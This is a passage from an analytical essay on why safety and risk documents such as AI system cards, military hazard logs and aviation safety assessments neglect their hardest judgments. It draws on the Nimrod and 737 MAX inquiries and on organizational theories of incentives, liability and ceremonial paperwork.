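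Two other cards came out weeks after their products. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card on 25 February. According to the card, the company did its safety testing before the launch. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in July that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

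As with the border-control assessment, late publication doesn't prove that the work was late. If the developers' accounts are accurate, they had the test results when they decided to release, and only outsiders had to decide without them. These cases are also prominent exceptions, so they can't show how often publication is late. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of release in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August.

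### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The legislature had found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). A system card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

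Every such report must give basic facts, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

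The law would have made Google's explanation harder to defend, because it counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others, whatever the developer calls the release. The law exempts access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but that would be a strained description of a public chatbot. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would now depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, since the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies often keep that number secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a missing report violates the law.

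A report published on time can still draw a conclusion that its tests don't support. For example, a developer might report that a model answered 60% of the questions on a virology test correctly, and conclude that it could not seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Unless the developer explains what score would have changed that conclusion, readers can't tell whether the result supports it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that most of their reports on dangerous capabilities had this fault. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a poorly supported conclusion may not count as either.

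For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies separately on information sharing and risk assessment. Eight received a higher grade for information sharing (Anthropic, for example, received a B+ for it and a C+ for risk assessment), and Meta received the same grade for both. The information-sharing grade also covers topics such as lobbying and voluntary pledges, so the gap is only a rough sign that companies disclose better than they analyze.

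## How do hazard analyses and threat models fail in engineering practice?

Most of the evidence on federal agencies and AI developers comes from counting missing or late documents and sections. Accident investigators can examine a single document more closely because they can question the people who wrote and approved it and compare its claims with the actual machine. Their findings show how an organization can pay for, finish and sign off a hazard analysis without dealing with the danger.

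### One row of a hazard log

A hazard log is usually a table with one row for each hazard, and most of its columns require judgment. The British Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells project teams to record how they evaluated each hazard and how much risk remains, and then either recommend further action or document that somebody has accepted the risk.

The row below covers the fire hazard that destroyed a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, in 2006. It arranges claims about the aircraft in the usual columns of a log. The claims come from *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, and the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

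| Column | Entry | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fire in a bay beside a fuel tank, where a hot-air duct runs (hazard H73) | The same |
| Cause | Fuel leaks from a pipe coupling onto the duct | Fuel could also overflow during air-to-air refuelling and run into the bay |
| Severity | Catastrophic | The crew could not reach a fire there |
| Likelihood | "Improbable": one coupling leak in a million flying hours | About one leak a fortnight by 2006 |
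| Control | Fire detection and suppression; insulated duct, in use only during engine start | No detection or suppression; gaps in the insulation; duct in use throughout flights |
| Status | "Open" and "Unclassified", later "Tolerable" | Risk still present |

Engineers first have to think of a hazard and decide how broadly to define it. Suppose they list ten independent ways for fuel to reach a duct as separate hazards, each with a probability of one in a million per flying hour. Each looks reassuring by itself, but the probability that at least one of them happens is about one in 100,000 per flying hour.

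The cause column left out fuel that a valve just ahead of the bay could release during air-to-air refuelling. The RAF already knew from experience that such fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and get back in through joints and seals. To add this cause to the log, somebody would have had to connect that experience with the hot duct inside.

Severity was easy to judge, since a fuel fire in flight can destroy an aircraft. The likelihood estimate, one leak in a million hours, was badly wrong. If that was the rate for a whole aircraft, nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce a leak every fortnight. It may have been the rate for a single coupling, of which each aircraft had many, but the Military Aviation Authority still considers it far too optimistic given the leaks the RAF had recorded.

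Engineers normally need judgment to decide how well a control will work, but here they only had to check whether it existed. A maintainer who knew the bay could have told them that it had no fire suppression, and a pilot could have told them that the duct was in use throughout the flight. These errors are evidence that hazard analyses can fail even where they need no judgment. They also affected the judgments, because a reader who believes that a bay has fire suppression has little reason to ask how often fuel leaks into it.

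The status column of a hazard log shows whether someone has declared the work on a hazard finished. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log*, one administrator normally adds, edits and closes the records, while everyone else can only read them. This keeps the log orderly but doesn't ensure that the person who closes a record understands the hazard.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, then exploded. All 14 people on board died. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War in 1982.

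The danger had built up in three stages. The manufacturer fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added an air-conditioning unit in about 1979, which kept the duct hot during flight. In about 1989 it added a permanent in-flight refuelling system. Fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, entered the bay and ignited on the duct. If so, every part of the aircraft worked as its designers had intended, and correct maintenance would not have prevented the fire.

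The safety case was the best opportunity to notice this combination. Regulations required a safety case for every type of military aircraft from September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's had begun in 2001. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft completed the third in 2005, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

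According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm what they already believed. The long record without a serious fire was evidence of safety under past conditions, but the aircraft were getting older, and the RAF had been flying them more intensively since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

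BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the fatal hazard, H73, was in both. For many of the unfinished hazards, the company only vaguely recommended "further work". At handover meetings in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were unfinished.

The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the project, without adequate supervision. QinetiQ sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work, though nobody at QinetiQ had read any of BAE's reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during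 a PowerPoint session.

The ministry's team then rated H73, one of the open hazards, as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". BAE had at least left a visible gap, but a reader of the finished log would have seen a decision instead.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, added almost no protection. BAE could assume that the ministry would check its work, while the ministry could rely on BAE's expertise and QinetiQ's signature. Haddon-Cave concluded that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking".

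The Nimrod safety case is a strong example of an organization finishing the document without finishing the analysis, but it's weaker evidence that the analysis went unfinished because it was difficult. BAE left 40% of the hazards open, but those weren't necessarily the hardest ones. The ministry was also going through years of cuts and reorganization, and its logistics organization was aiming to cut costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave accused the people behind the safety case of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", but attributed the ministry's wider problems to structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference. In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

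### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who wrote them and how. He wanted the armed services, which operate the aircraft, and their regulator to write the cases instead of hiring industry to do it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, very few people had known the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site.

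Each type of aircraft should have one concise safety case, backed by a single risk register and kept up to date for as long as the aircraft flies. Haddon-Cave summarized this standard as "succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite". Military safety cases had become long partly because consultants needed to justify their invoices. The cases also gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so readers could not easily find the few that mattered.

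Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case". Someone who has to show that an aircraft is safe will look for supporting evidence, and may stop once there is enough to fill the document. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, had suggested the more modest claim that the risks are under control, with a list of where they are not yet. The writers can then admit that a hazard is still open without contradicting the document's main conclusion.

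Kelly described several traps in writing safety cases in a 2008 article that the Military Aviation Authority summarizes. If engineers write the case after the design is final, they may discover a fault that is too expensive to fix and end up writing an apology for it: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." Kelly also thought organizations should worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. The oil companies' nearly identical spill plans fit that warning.

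Few of these criticisms were new. Lord Cullen, who had earlier investigated the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, heard many of them during an inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod safety case.

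The ministry followed only part of Haddon-Cave's advice. The Military Aviation Authority now makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing risk, but it has kept the name "safety case" and a definition very close to the one he wanted to replace. It also acknowledges that the cases it regulates are too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting them to the claim of safety.

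### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod analysis was wrong when the ministry accepted it. The safety analysis for the Boeing 737 MAX did not keep up with changes to the design.

The MAX had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. It activated repeatedly before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then asked an international team to review how it had certified the aircraft in March 2017. The team had an independent chairman and included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

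The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it needed more power to move the nose. That change should have led engineers to reconsider the functional hazard assessment, which identifies how each function could fail and how serious the failure would be, and the system safety assessment, which examines whether the design keeps those risks low enough. The reviewers found that Boeing had not consistently updated either.

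In assessing what would happen if the software activated when it shouldn't, Boeing used an assumption from FAA guidance that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would act immediately to reduce them. In a hazard log, the pilots' response would, in effect, have been the safeguard against this hazard. The crews in the two accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The reviewers suggested that the certification process had not anticipated the crews' workload, and asked whether it took enough account of multiple alarms and surprise.

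Relying on the assumption wasn't obviously careless, because it came from official guidance and had worked well on earlier aircraft. But the reviewers found that Boeing had reused data, architecture and assumptions from a previous aircraft without checking thoroughly enough that they still applied. This resembles copying a safety case from another hospital. Much of the copied material may be correct, which makes the outdated part harder to notice.

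The FAA's test pilots knew that the MCAS software had become more powerful, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know this when recommending that Boeing take over approval of the system (The Columbian, *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737*). The assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about pilots' reactions (*Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, a later article in the same newspaper). The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not include MCAS among them. That omission was a form of screening out, although it reduced the regulator's attention without removing the need for an assessment.

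Boeing employees did much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, a common arrangement in aviation. The reviewers found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, though they did not object to delegation itself. They also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the approval work. In September 2020, a House committee went further and blamed Boeing's management for a lack of transparency, Axios reported.

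Yet the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. An auditor who checked only whether the required steps were completed could therefore have approved the project. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

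Failure to update resembles deferral, because the analysis of the final design comes too late or never. But it's harder to detect than a missing document, because the file contains an assessment dated before the approval, and most of the text may have been right when it was written. Part of the remedy is the "live" hazard log that the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11* (2007) calls for, which reflects the current design. Anybody can compare a version number in the log with the one on the drawings, but somebody still has to judge whether the difference matters, and Boeing got that judgment wrong about MCAS.

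### Limits of accident cases

Investigators examined these two hazard analyses because aircraft had crashed. Nobody has examined a comparable random sample of aircraft that didn't crash, so we can't tell from the Nimrod whether leaving 40% of hazards open was unusual. If a dozen aircraft with good safety records had the same proportion open, it would look more like the normal state of such logs than a warning sign.

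These failures are rare. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported that the worldwide five-year average in 2019 was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and credited FAA certification with a major part in that record. Most hazard assessments under that system were not followed by a disaster, but a lack of accidents doesn't prove that the assessments were good. The Nimrod XV230, for example, was the first of its type to enter RAF service, in October 1969, and flew for nearly 37 years before the fire.

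The decisive row is also easier to find in hindsight. Investigators knew to look for a fire near a hot duct, whereas the engineers had to consider every hazard on the aircraft without knowing which one would kill somebody. That difference makes it harder to say how many careful, competent engineers would have connected the refuelling valve with the duct, though it doesn't excuse approving reports that nobody had read.

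The same problem affects claims about the remedy. Haddon-Cave was confident that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites this to support the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively. The facts fit that view, but they also fit the view that the RAF needed a good inspection of the hot ducts, with or without a structured argument. *Safety Cases*, a paper on how to test the method, proposes studying the intermediate steps by which a safety case is supposed to help, both when the process goes well and when it goes badly. Researchers would need access to ordinary projects to do this.

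### Threat modelling in software teams

Research on threat modelling does include ordinary projects, because security researchers can interview software teams that have had no disaster. One common method, Microsoft's STRIDE, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team draws a diagram of how data move through its product, then considers each kind of threat at each point. For the hospital's triage software, the team might ask under "tampering" who could alter a patient's pulse reading before the software receives it.

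The STRIDE list helps people think of threats but doesn't settle which ones are real or worth fixing. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024), the published plan for an experiment, describes earlier trials that measured how productively people used STRIDE, what share of the threats they listed were correct, and what share of the correct threats they found. Researchers can measure that last share only if they already have a list of the correct threats, which a team working on a new product doesn't have. None of the earlier studies the plan reviews investigated how to help people judge whether a suggested threat is real. AI developers must make the same kind of judgment when they decide which routes to a catastrophe to test for.

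The plan also summarizes interviews at four organizations that use agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and change it often. Employees described several obstacles to adopting threat analysis but agreed that it made their products more secure. This is some evidence against the idea that teams skip the work because they think it is useless. Frequent changes create the same difficulty as on the 737 MAX, because a threat model written in March may not describe the product that customers use in June.

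The interview studies can't show how many software teams do threat modelling, because of how researchers chose the participants. *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) draws on interviews with 11 security experts who already practised it, at companies that included vehicle makers and security consultancies, so the sample excluded teams that never do it. *DASP* (2022) covers a wider group of 28 practitioners (19 engineers and nine security professionals) and examines what would have to change for teams to adopt security practices. The researchers recruited from their own industry contacts, and 13 of the 22 specialists they invited did not take part. People who agree to an interview about security practices probably care more about them than the average developer.

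A team can also do threat modelling regularly and still leave out the people at risk. For example, a diagram of a messaging service may show anyone with the right password as the owner of the account, which misses the main threat to someone whose violent partner knows the password. Human-centred threat modelling tries to correct this by studying how people understand the threats they face.

For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers in the field. The researchers described emotional strain, ethical dilemmas and institutional barriers that made it hard to turn their findings into practical changes. A product team doing this work would probably face some of the same difficulties, but the interviews don't show how often product teams try it, because the participants were researchers.

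The best evidence that threat modelling can work comes from New York City Cyber Command, the city's main digital defence organization. *The Battle for New York* describes how Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced it there by training 25 people, including engineers, analysts, support staff and managers, to apply it to their own duties. Thirty days later, 23 of them still used the concepts in their daily work, according to TechBeacon's *How to defend enterprise apps with threat modeling*.

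TechBeacon also reported that within four months the organization had blocked 541 additional intrusion attempts, caught attempts to hijack five privileged user accounts and found three vulnerabilities in its servers. Before the training, the staff had been busy responding to current threats. The quick change suggests that, at least here, lack of time and training mattered more than reluctance to think about what could go wrong.

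The study covered a single organization whose whole purpose is security, and one of the researchers worked there. A company whose engineers earn their bonuses by shipping new features might not keep up the habit for 30 days. The 541 blocked attempts are hard to interpret, because many might have failed anyway. The three server vulnerabilities are better evidence, because they were specific weaknesses that an attacker could have used and the staff could fix.

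## Why does the document that needs the most judgment suffer?

The New York staff took up threat modelling soon after somebody taught them how, so some neglect of hard documents must come from a lack of time or training. Economists, sociologists and safety researchers have proposed other explanations, including one in which much of the neglect is sensible. Several of them were writing about schools, audits or wages rather than safety documents, but their theories are useful here if they predict which parts of a document organizations neglect and when. It also matters which theory is right, because they imply different remedies.

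### Rewards for work that others can check

Opponents of paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some better than others, and the worker decides how much attention to give each.

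Suppose the cost to the worker depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂, and the employer pays a bonus of α₁ for each unit of measured work on the first task and α₂ on the second. The worker adds attention to a task until the bonus no longer covers the cost of a little more. That cost is the same for both tasks, so the worker will divide attention between them only if α₁ = α₂. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus on the first draws all the worker's attention to it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed wage. This works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide that work between the tasks as the employer asks.

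In an invented example, someone writing a safety document has one day left and can complete either a checkable item, such as a list of software versions, or a judgment item, such as an estimate of how often nurses will overrule the software. Reviewers credit an item in proportion to its worth, but only when they notice it.

| Item | Worth to safety | Chance that reviewers notice | Expected reward |
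|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable item | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Judgment item | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Judgment item, with more expert reviewers | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |

With the original reviewers, even a diligent, honest author who follows the rewards does the checkable item, and safety gains 1 instead of 5. Raising the rate at which reviewers notice the judgment item to 20% is enough to reverse the choice (the tipping point is 18%). The choice would also reverse if reviewers noticed the checkable item less than half the time, because its reward would fall below the judgment item's 0.5.

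If this account is right, organizations will neglect whatever their readers can't or don't check, at any stage of a project, including easy facts that nobody asks for. That fits the model cards better than the difficulty of judgment alone does. Developers rarely reported carbon emissions, which take little judgment to fill in but probably earn them no credit. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the cards for more accurate models were less likely to have a risk section.

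Even work that is easy to count can be late, though. Homeland Security could count who had taken its online privacy course, but half of headquarters still missed the deadline, presumably because missing it had few consequences. In addition, Holmstrom and Milgrom's own evidence concerns employment rather than documents. They cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ sales staff rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure.

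Besides better measurement, the model implies that an employer should weaken the rewards for measured work, for example by no longer praising teams for the share of fields they fill in. The employer could also split the job, giving the tasks that are hardest to monitor to one person and the easiest to another. A hospital would then not ask the same safety officer to write the hazard analysis and chase the training records.

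Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that it is never best to make two people jointly responsible for a task, because both then bear the risk of an unlucky measurement. The Nimrod safety case went wrong because each organization relied on the others to check the work. That is a different problem, but the advice against joint responsibility would have applied there too.

### The danger of writing it down

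The example assumes that an author gets credit for naming a hazard. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a published lecture to chartered accountants, the accounting scholar Michael Power gave a reason to expect blame instead. Auditors exist to deal with a primary risk, that a company's accounts are wrong. Power argued that they were increasingly preoccupied with a secondary risk, that of losing money or reputation themselves. He argued that the same was happening in other professions, insurers and government agencies.

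Auditors hesitated to say publicly whether a company's internal controls were effective, because they might be liable if they were wrong. They tended to give opinions on management's processes instead. Power thought this was rational for each firm but bad for a society that relies on such people to handle its risks. A safety team can do the same thing by writing forty pages about how it held its hazard meetings and one page about the hazards.

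When a court reads a safety document after an accident, it already knows the outcome. If the document named the danger, it shows that the organization knew about it. Courts have traditionally been wary of letting hindsight influence a verdict, but *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision.

Suppose the risk of lawsuits and bad press lowers the expected reward for naming the hazard in the example by 0.3. Then, even with the more expert reviewers, the reward for the judgment item falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the author goes back to the checkable item. More readers may not help, because they can raise the chance of blame as well as credit.

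Companies can also write a candid report and then restrict who sees it. In March 1984 a gas explosion on the Piper Alpha platform forced an evacuation by helicopter but killed nobody. According to the safety researcher Drew Rae, the operator, Occidental, did not share its internal report even with the safety committee. Four years later another explosion and fire destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. Fear of exposure would produce this kind of secrecy, but companies also withhold reports for other reasons.

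Having no document is also dangerous. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, wrote in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight* (2017) that 28% of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in Horsley's organization were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their authors. Horsley explained that organizations often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and may use them after an incident to say "yes, we had a policy for that".

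Fear of exposure should therefore lead organizations to write documents that describe procedures at length and admit little, especially where the public can read them and courts can halt projects. Impact statements look much like this. Recent ones are very long, and the older ones that Culhane audited gave almost no probabilities. Federal privacy assessments, which courts have seldom enforced, are often missing.

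Fear of legal liability explains the gaps in model cards less well. A hobbyist who publishes a free model probably has little to fear from a court, and a frank list of limitations might even offer some protection, yet most hobbyists leave out the limitations. The Nimrod safety case wasn't candid even though it was an internal document.

If exposure is the main problem, lawmakers could protect candid hazard analyses from use in court, or let companies send a confidential version to the regulator. But secrecy would also exclude outside readers who might notice a missing hazard. Lawmakers could instead penalize an organization more heavily for a hazard it left out than for one it wrote down. Authors would then have more to fear from omitting a hazard than from recording it, but they would still be thinking about how the document could be used against them. Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk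 management*, from a research centre at the London School of Economics, asks when people who keep risk registers become distracted by how the registers might be used in a later investigation, and whether this crowds out managing the risk.

### Money already spent

An analysis is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of a serious fault that would cost the company 50, and an analysis costing 1 would find it. During design, the repair costs 5, so the analysis saves an expected 4.5 (10% of the difference between 50 and 5). After the company has built the product and announced a launch date, the repair costs 60. The company would rather risk losing 50 than spend 60, so the analysis can't change its decision and the money spent on it is wasted.

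Suppose the fault would also cost patients and neighbours 150. The late repair is still worth making for everyone as a whole, but not for the company, so the company now has a reason not to look for the fault.

The company may still need the document because someone has made it a condition of going ahead. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) point out that some safety documents help work start despite an organizational block, such as a contractual requirement. An author in that position has to write something a manager can sign this week. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice.

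If timing is the cause, late documents should describe the system adequately but be weakest on alternatives, design changes and conditions for stopping. The three privacy assessments that GAO examined in 2005 roughly fit this pattern, since they covered the data better than the design choices. The Nimrod is an extreme case of committing to a system before assessing it, since the RAF had flown the aircraft for three decades before anyone began its safety case.

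Timing doesn't explain the blank sections on Hugging Face, where developers can add limitations at any time. Late assessments can also matter if the rule requiring them is binding, as when some agencies withdrew AI tools at the April 2026 deadline.

The obvious remedy is to make the document due before the contract or the announcement. But an early author may have little to describe, as the small-business agency complained to GAO, and the design may change afterwards, as MCAS's did. Authors would have to address whether to go ahead while stopping is still a realistic option, then revisit the answer whenever the design changes.

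### Ceremony and fantasy documents

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so many departments, programmes and procedures that are only loosely connected to daily work. They argued that society comes to regard certain structures as the proper way to run a school or a company. An organization that adopts those structures gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they make it more efficient. Using an accepted technique also displays responsibility and helps avoid "claims of negligence".

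Comparing the official structure closely with the work would make the inconsistencies public, so organizations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They leave goals vague (in Meyer and Rowan's example, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"), delegate the work to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. Outsiders often help by not looking closely. Decoupling doesn't have to be cynical. Staff may work hard behind the scenes to make things run well, and Meyer and Rowan thought mutual confidence might be the best way to get good work from people whose formal rules don't fit their circumstances.

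Regulators can add to the distance between the document and the danger. Power describes a style of regulation in which officials rely on a company's own system of controls and inspect the company less if that system seems good. Power warns that such systems may suggest more control than anyone has. Power's later article *The risk management of nothing* (2009) concludes that company-wide risk management provides security that is limited at best and illusory at worst.

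For some disasters, people may be able to produce only a show of control. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examines plans for nuclear meltdowns, nuclear attacks and gigantic oil spills. He calls them "fantasy documents" because they have no chance of working but serve as symbols of control. Clarke and Perrow made a similar argument about the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where the planners had little or no relevant experience. They argued that organizations used such plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, extends the idea to reports written after a disaster, often to prove that somebody in authority has "done something".

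If these documents are ceremonial, they should resemble one another across an industry, because they have the same audience, and they should have little effect on daily work. The nearly identical oil spill plans that mentioned walruses fit the first prediction well. The Nimrod safety case fits the second, since hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew it existed.

Clarke's theory also predicts that the sections on unprecedented events will be the worst, however much time the writers have. BP's claim about how much oil it could recover looks like a fantasy of this kind, although BP could have made a better estimate. The Gulf had already had the Ixtoc spill, and engineers can test a skimmer at sea.

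Scott and colleagues conclude that agencies mostly don't just go through the motions, which counts against the ceremonial view. The GAO survey in which nearly all the agencies called their privacy assessments beneficial doesn't clearly count against it, because Meyer and Rowan expect organizations with ceremonial procedures to display confidence in them. If praise and complaints both fit the theory, a researcher can't test it by asking people for their opinions, and would have to check whether anybody had changed their work because of the document.

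An inspector who accepts this explanation should spend less time on the file and more on the work, such as by asking the night nurses what they do when they disagree with the triage software. Meyer and Rowan would expect organizations to turn these visits into ceremonies too. When nobody understands an event, regulators who insist on an answer are asking for a fantasy. They would have to let authors write "we don't know" and treat that as a reason for caution about the project.

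### Reassurance without evidence

People may also believe their own documents. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They say it appears in both the history of accidents and everyday safety work.

A review can look thorough and still provide almost no information. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a review approves 98% of the safe systems and 95% of the dangerous ones. It approves 882 safe systems and 95 dangerous ones, so an approved system still has a 9.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 10% before the review. But the project now has a signed approval, and people may relax. If the review had caught half the dangerous systems, the chance would have fallen to 5.4%. QinetiQ could hardly have found a fault in the Nimrod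 safety case before approving it, because nobody there had read BAE's reports.

Unlike fear of exposure, this explanation can apply even when the author doesn't know about the danger. It predicts documents that are complete and on time, with a confident answer in the hardest section, especially where a long record without accidents makes the answer seem obvious. It fits the ministry staff who assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", but not the BAE representatives who knew the work was incomplete and deliberately kept quiet about the unfinished hazards. It also explains little about blank model cards, because a blank card doesn't reassure anyone.

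Studies of safety staff suggest how organizations get into this position. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) argue that safety work is primarily a performance, and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. In their ethnography, Provan and colleagues found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and on demonstrating safety, and often could not state an objective for what they were doing. Someone who can't say what a task is for will also struggle to say what result would be bad news. According to Peter Bateman's summary in a New Zealand trade magazine, Ben Hutchinson found that health and safety audits were poor at detecting weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort.

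If this is the problem, more assurance of the same kind will make it worse. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander ask whether confidence in estimates of how likely an accident is can be justified. Organizations prefer experts to non-experts, combine several opinions, and use formal techniques to collect them, all of which raises confidence in the analysis. Before a review begins, an organization could write down which findings would stop the project. It could also insert a known fault into the material to see whether the reviewers notice.

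### The case for skipping

Skipping an analysis is often the right decision. Suppose an agency has 1,000 projects, of which 20 would do serious harm. A full assessment takes 200 working days and a screening form takes one. Assessing every project would take 200,000 days. If the agency screens every project and fully assesses the 100 that the form flags, including 18 of the harmful ones, the work takes only 21,000 days and misses two harmful projects. Finding those two would mean assessing the other 900 projects, which would take 90,000 days for each harmful project found. The analysts could probably prevent more harm by spending that time on other work, unless one of the two could lead to a disaster like the Macondo well blowout.

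Standard text has a similar defence. A paragraph on landslide precautions may contain what engineers learned from several ruptured pipelines, and an author who starts from scratch is likely to lose some of it. Reviewers who know the standard version can also go straight to what the author changed.

Extra documents take attention away from the important ones. *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety*, an open textbook, suggests that organizations with too many procedures may need to "declutter" them to keep the focus on what matters. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that military safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

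*From sensible to stupid*, a commentary in the New Zealand trade magazine *Safeguard*, argues that a legal duty to minimize risk has no end point because there is always something more to do. It observes that workplace deaths fell significantly for a decade, then levelled off while the compliance burden kept growing. The plateau doesn't prove that the later paperwork was useless, since the easiest improvements may have come first, but it gives no reason to think that more paperwork would help.

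Organizations would sensibly put the least work into documents where serious harm is least likely, but the evidence that they do so is mixed. Larger solar projects got fuller environmental reviews, and Homeland Security put more work into its border-control programme than into routine systems. But developers of medical, legal and financial models did not document risks significantly more often than other developers, and pipeline assessments described very different landslide risks in nearly the same words.

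The defence works better for choosing between projects than between sections of one document. Once an agency has decided that a project is dangerous enough to need a full statement, it can sensibly save time on the list of local birds, but not on analysing the effect that made the statement necessary.

Where the defence holds, the remedy is to require fewer documents and concentrate on the dangerous projects. Someone independent would still have to examine a sample of the projects the agency skipped, because the agency would save just as many days if it screened badly.

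## What makes organizations do the difficult analysis?

If organizations neglect whatever nobody checks, one remedy is to appoint someone who checks the document and can stop the project. Britain did this for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster. Other governments have relied on reviewers who can only advise, on judges, on the public, or on a duty to plan. Each remedy has drawbacks, and some have increased the number of documents much more than they have improved their content.

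### Approval before operation

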